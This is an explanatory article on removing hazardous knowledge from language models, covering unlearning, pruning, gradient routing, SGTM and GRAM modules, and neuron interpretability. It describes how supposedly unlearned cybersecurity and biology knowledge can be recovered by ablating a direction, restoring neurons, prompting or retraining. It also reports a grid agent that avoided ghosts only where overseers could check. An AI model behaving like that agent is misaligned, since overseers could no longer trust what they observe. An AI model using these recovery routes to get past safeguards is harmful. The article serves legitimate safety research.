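The unlearning methods that looked best on the standard test worked much like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times as active on such text but stayed weak on other text, and their output disrupted the calculation of the answer. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes an experiment on two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

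With four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in the last ones. According to 新智元, unlearning made a group of neurons, which are active on all text, 3 to 50 times as strong, and hundreds of times as strong with TAR. These methods also did more damage to the models' performance on other subjects.

In some of the models, returning a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

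Restoring neurons is slightly weaker evidence than removing a direction, because the restored neurons come from the original model and could bring back some of the missing knowledge. This is unlikely to explain much, since Shone and Dunlap's companion study found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Removing a direction adds nothing to the model. One direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must come from what is left.

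This kind of concealment usually differs from refusal. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction that controlled refusals in models that had unlearned hazardous biology. It found a clear one in only one model, where removing it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to zero. A test designed to get around refusals could therefore miss knowledge hidden in another way.

A week after Shone and Dunlap's study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reported a similar gap in a controlled experiment. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten specific information, but the results changed when the researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. This method needs no access to the model's weights, and it bears on the second claim, that nobody can elicit the behaviour.

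Neither study shows that complete removal is impossible. Inc. Russia says this of Shone and Dunlap's results, which apply to particular models and methods. Infobae adds that Shone and Dunlap did not measure whether the models could give practical help with a cyberattack, which takes more than picking the right answer from four options.

### How far this applies to pruning

Most of these models lost their abilities through fine-tuning, which can add new mechanisms to a network, such as by strengthening a neuron until its output masks an answer. Pruning alone only sets weights to zero, so it cannot create such a neuron in this way, although fine-tuning after pruning could.

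Deletion can still block an ability without removing the knowledge behind it. Suppose a model works out an answer in its middle layers, and a few neurons in later layers carry it to the output. Those late neurons would get high scores for the unwanted behaviour, and deleting them would lower the model's test score, but the middle layers would still work out the answer. Retraining on a few facts could then build a new route to the output that would also serve other facts, the same pattern Deeb and Roger found after fine-tuning.

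Small deletions seem especially likely to leave knowledge behind because many neurons contribute to a single fact. Deleting neurons or attention heads also doesn't change the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) propose in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that overlooking this layer is partly why adversarial prompts or retraining can often recover knowledge that other methods were supposed to erase.

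Pruning might even undo unlearning that only hides knowledge. If a few dozen strengthened neurons are hiding an answer, deleting them could have about the same effect as restoring them. Ordinary pruning rules would probably keep neurons that are active on all text, but a rule calibrated on text that doesn't cover cybersecurity could easily delete neurons that respond only to that subject. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest this risk, but they restored neurons rather than pruning them.

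Researchers could apply Deeb and Roger's test to pruning. They would use all the facts to choose which weights to delete, keep those weights at zero, retrain the remaining weights on $T$ and test on $V$. If accuracy on $V$ stayed near chance while the unpruned model did well after the same retraining, that would be much better evidence of removal than a low benchmark score. Lo and colleagues did not split their data this way.

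It is also unclear whether pruning resists retraining better than other unlearning methods do. Lo and colleagues compared one pruning rule with random deletion, while Deeb and Roger compared several kinds of fine-tuning. A fair comparison would match the methods on how much they reduce general ability, then retrain every model on the same data for the same number of steps. Pruning would not need to resist retraining for long to do better, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

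How hard it must be to recover an ability depends on who can change the model. If users can only send prompts to a model on the company's own servers, blocking every practical way of eliciting the ability may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not always require complete removal but warn that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure. Once a company releases the weights, anyone can retrain them, so the amount of retraining needed to recover the ability also matters. According to a summary of *selective gradient masking*, which prepares a network during training so that abilities can be removed from it, recovering the lost abilities took seven times as much retraining as with traditional unlearning.

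## Training networks so that a part can be removed

In targeted pruning, developers search a trained network for the parts that produce an ability, but those parts often have other functions too. Developers can instead reserve components for the ability before training, arrange training so that the ability develops there, and delete those components afterwards. LayerDrop also prepares a network to lose parts, but it does not control what each part learns.

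A simpler way to keep an ability out of a network is data filtering, or leaving the relevant text out of the training data. Filtering depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for trusted users has to train it separately.

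### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, train on all the data but control which parts of the network learn from which examples. Each labelled example comes with a mask $m$ for the activations $h$ of certain layers:

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(h)$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back through it. Since $m$ and $1-m$ add up to 1, $h'$ always equals $h$. Unlike a dropout mask, this mask therefore doesn't change the network's output, only what the network learns.

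Take a network with two units, one ordinary ("core") and one reserved for virology. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight, which starts at 1, and the output is the sum of the two. The loss is half the squared error. A training step uses two examples:

- A virology text has input 2 and target 5. The output is $2 + 2 = 4$, which is 1 too low, so each weight's gradient is $-1 \times 2 = -2$.
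- An ordinary text has input 1 and target 3. The output is $1 + 1 = 2$, again 1 too low, so each weight's gradient is $-1$.

The mask for the virology text is 0 for the core unit and 1 for the reserved unit. The mask for the ordinary text is all ones.

| | Core weight | Reserved weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the virology text | −2, masked to 0 | −2 |
| Gradient from the ordinary text | −1 | −1 |
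| Total | −1 | −3 |
| Weight after a step of size 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Without the mask, both weights would have moved to 1.3. The mask kept the virology text from changing the core weight, so deleting the reserved unit removes everything the network learned from that text. It also removes some of what the network learned from the ordinary text, because that text changed both weights.

Cloud and colleagues call their full procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They add extra neurons to some layers, train the whole network with masks, delete the extra neurons and then fine-tune briefly on ordinary data to repair the damage. They tested whether it could remove stories that mention forests or trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When some of these stories were unlabeled, the method removed the topic better than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest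 stories. However, the model performed worse on other stories, and its performance fell further as they routed more data.

With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. After correcting for the general damage to their own model, Cloud and colleagues found that it resisted retraining only about as well as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The advantage of this early version was therefore that it handled missing labels better.

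They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose on two kinds of text.

| | Hazardous biology text | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after deletion | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair, then retraining on two biology examples | +0.18 | +0.03 |

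Deletion at first damaged the model's performance on ordinary text more than on the target text. The damage to performance on the target became the larger of the two only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, and two examples are a mild test of whether the knowledge can come back. But the gap remained when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

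### Why unlabelled examples may settle in the same place

An unlabelled virology text has no mask, so training on it can update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues argue that most of what the network learns from it will still end up in the reserved part, an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first build useful features in that part, and these features help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

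In the two-unit example, suppose training on labelled texts has raised the reserved weight to 1.45 while the core weight is still 1. For an unlabelled virology text with input 2 and target 5, the network then outputs 4.9. The error is 0.1 instead of 1, so the core weight's gradient is −0.2 instead of −2.

Absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each subject its own expert and uses only one expert per layer at a time. In the story experiment, DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories to the ordinary expert, which learned about forests from them. So deleting the forest expert removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

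The idea can apply to behaviour as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond they wanted it to reach and a ghost they wanted it to avoid. They could check which square the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they could check. Ordinary training penalised the agent only when they saw it reach a ghost, so it learned to avoid ghosts where they could check and to go to nearby ghosts where they could not.

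With gradient routing, each episode with oversight trained one of two experts, depending on which square the agent had reached. The researchers then deleted the other expert and kept only the diamond expert. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much. The agent learned to seek diamonds even where nobody could check, which a score based on visible behaviour could not guarantee. However, the experiment used a five-by-five grid with two possible goals, and the approach works only if the network still behaves coherently after the deletion.

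### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed Cloud and colleagues' method in two ways. The original masks act on activations, so the labelled text can still update the weights leading out of a masked unit. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the unreserved weights to zero. It also switches off the reserved part for some ordinary examples, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

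| Training example | Reserved part during prediction | What the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | Whole network |

They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved parts, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage of Spanish into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

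Gradient measurements partly support the absorption argument. Spanish text without a mask produced much larger updates than English text in the reserved part of the network, but updates of similar size in the rest. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure it.

A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. The test compared SGTM with a weak filter that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, its final performance was between theirs. This is probably because chemistry and medicine articles contain some biology, and SGTM could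 train on those articles while still sending some of their biology to the reserved part. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never had anything removed.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
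| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The claim that SGTM takes seven times as much retraining as ordinary unlearning rests on a comparison with one unlearning method on one small model, and filtering did about as well as SGTM. The absolute amount of retraining may be more informative. Restoring the ability took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). That is close to learning the subject again, whereas in some unlearned models a small edit revealed concealed answers.

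The SGTM model's resistance may come partly from its slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match that performance, and the two models recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

### Several removable modules in one model

In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic extended the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each MLP in the transformer becomes a sum:

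$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the ordinary MLP and is always on. Each other $E_i$ is a small extra MLP for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. With four extra modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A company could switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it. The rest of the network learns from each virology batch with a probability that the researchers choose, which was 0.5 in their main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but separates the knowledge less well. The researchers also switched on a random module for some batches of ordinary text, so that general performance would not depend on which modules were present.

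The compute ratio measures a model's performance against that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. On children's stories, a 26-million-parameter GRAM model had a ratio of 0.61 on one topic with that topic's module off, while a filtered model, which had never seen the topic, had 0.65. Both are well above zero because general language skills help with any topic. The GRAM model averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for filtered models.

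The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed subject did little to bring it back. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible. This attack was small compared with the one in the SGTM test, which used 92 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would partly restore a removed subject even in a filtered model.

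A simpler method did just as well here. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. However, GRAM's modules worked well together, while switching on several adapters at once made the model worse. GRAM also did better when half the training data had no labels, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as hazardous material in an unusual format. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question.

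The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its training settings.

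Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. Nobody has tested the method at the scale of the largest models, and the experiments measured next-token prediction instead of practical tasks. Roland and colleagues do not know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

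Some knowledge may also be too entangled to separate. A model that understands general biology already has much of what it needs to understand dangerous biology, whichever modules are chosen. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) produced models with different degrees of entanglement by using SGTM for between 0% and 100% of training steps. It found that reserving parameters for a subject also makes the model's representation of that subject more distinct from the rest. Training can therefore reduce entanglement, at least in how a model stores two subjects, even where the subjects themselves overlap.

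A model could also work out the missing knowledge again or read it in its prompt. In a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one answer to this objection was that the developer of a closed model can monitor prompts, and that an attacker would have to supply a great deal of material. This answer is weaker once the weights are public.

### Do separable parts form by themselves?

All of these methods are based on the assumption that ordinary training doesn't separate a network's functions into different parts. If it did, developers could find those parts after training and wouldn't need the labels and masks.

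Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a middle course that encourages separation without specifying what should go where. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained at the end. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many different functions.

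They then used pruning to find the circuit for a task, which is the smallest set of components that can perform it. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask that left on as few components as possible while keeping the loss on that task low, and they fixed the other components at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. For example, choosing the right quotation mark to close a string took two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, the other recorded whether it was single or double, and the head carried that information to the end of the string.

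Deleting the small circuits from the intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models depended on them. But the parts were not exclusive to their tasks. The main components of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only nine of them, so removing those components could disturb other functions. The models also required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to match the most capable systems.

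A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program later repeated the work on English text and found that the pruned circuits could be unfaithful, meaning that they worked differently from the original model. In one test, pruning had to find a circuit that followed male names with "is" and female names with "when", a nonsense pattern that no model would have learned. It found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten. Pruning had evidently built a new behaviour from parts that the model used for something else.

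Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could then find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, which suggests they had found the right answers on the pruning data by using the second name instead.

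These tests mostly fixed the removed components at zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. They are evidence against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, a circuit for counting brackets, the explanation correctly predicted new mistakes by the unpruned model, which is good evidence that it was faithful. A circuit that can produce a behaviour may not be the one the model uses, so for anyone who wants to remove the behaviour, deleting the circuit from the intact model is a more direct test.

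### The dispute over single-purpose neurons

In the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main purpose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main purpose in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 7% had two related purposes, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

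Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he helped present it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now says it detects a V shape, which would also explain why it responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, so the change must come from better tools, a different standard for what counts as one meaning, or both.

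Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He said that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper with more of the evidence was still to come.

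HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars. Deleting the neuron would affect the recognition of both, whether or not one phrase can describe everything it does.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on the essay, describes the hope that researchers who fully understood a network could deactivate the parts responsible for cheating or deceiving, but warns that Cammarata may be wrong. Even if he is right, a neuron that serves only one purpose may not be the only neuron serving it. Cammarata expects deceptive behaviour to come from many smaller building blocks. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when they are active together. Deleting either one might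 disrupt the plan, but it would also make the model worse at recognising pointed objects or socks.
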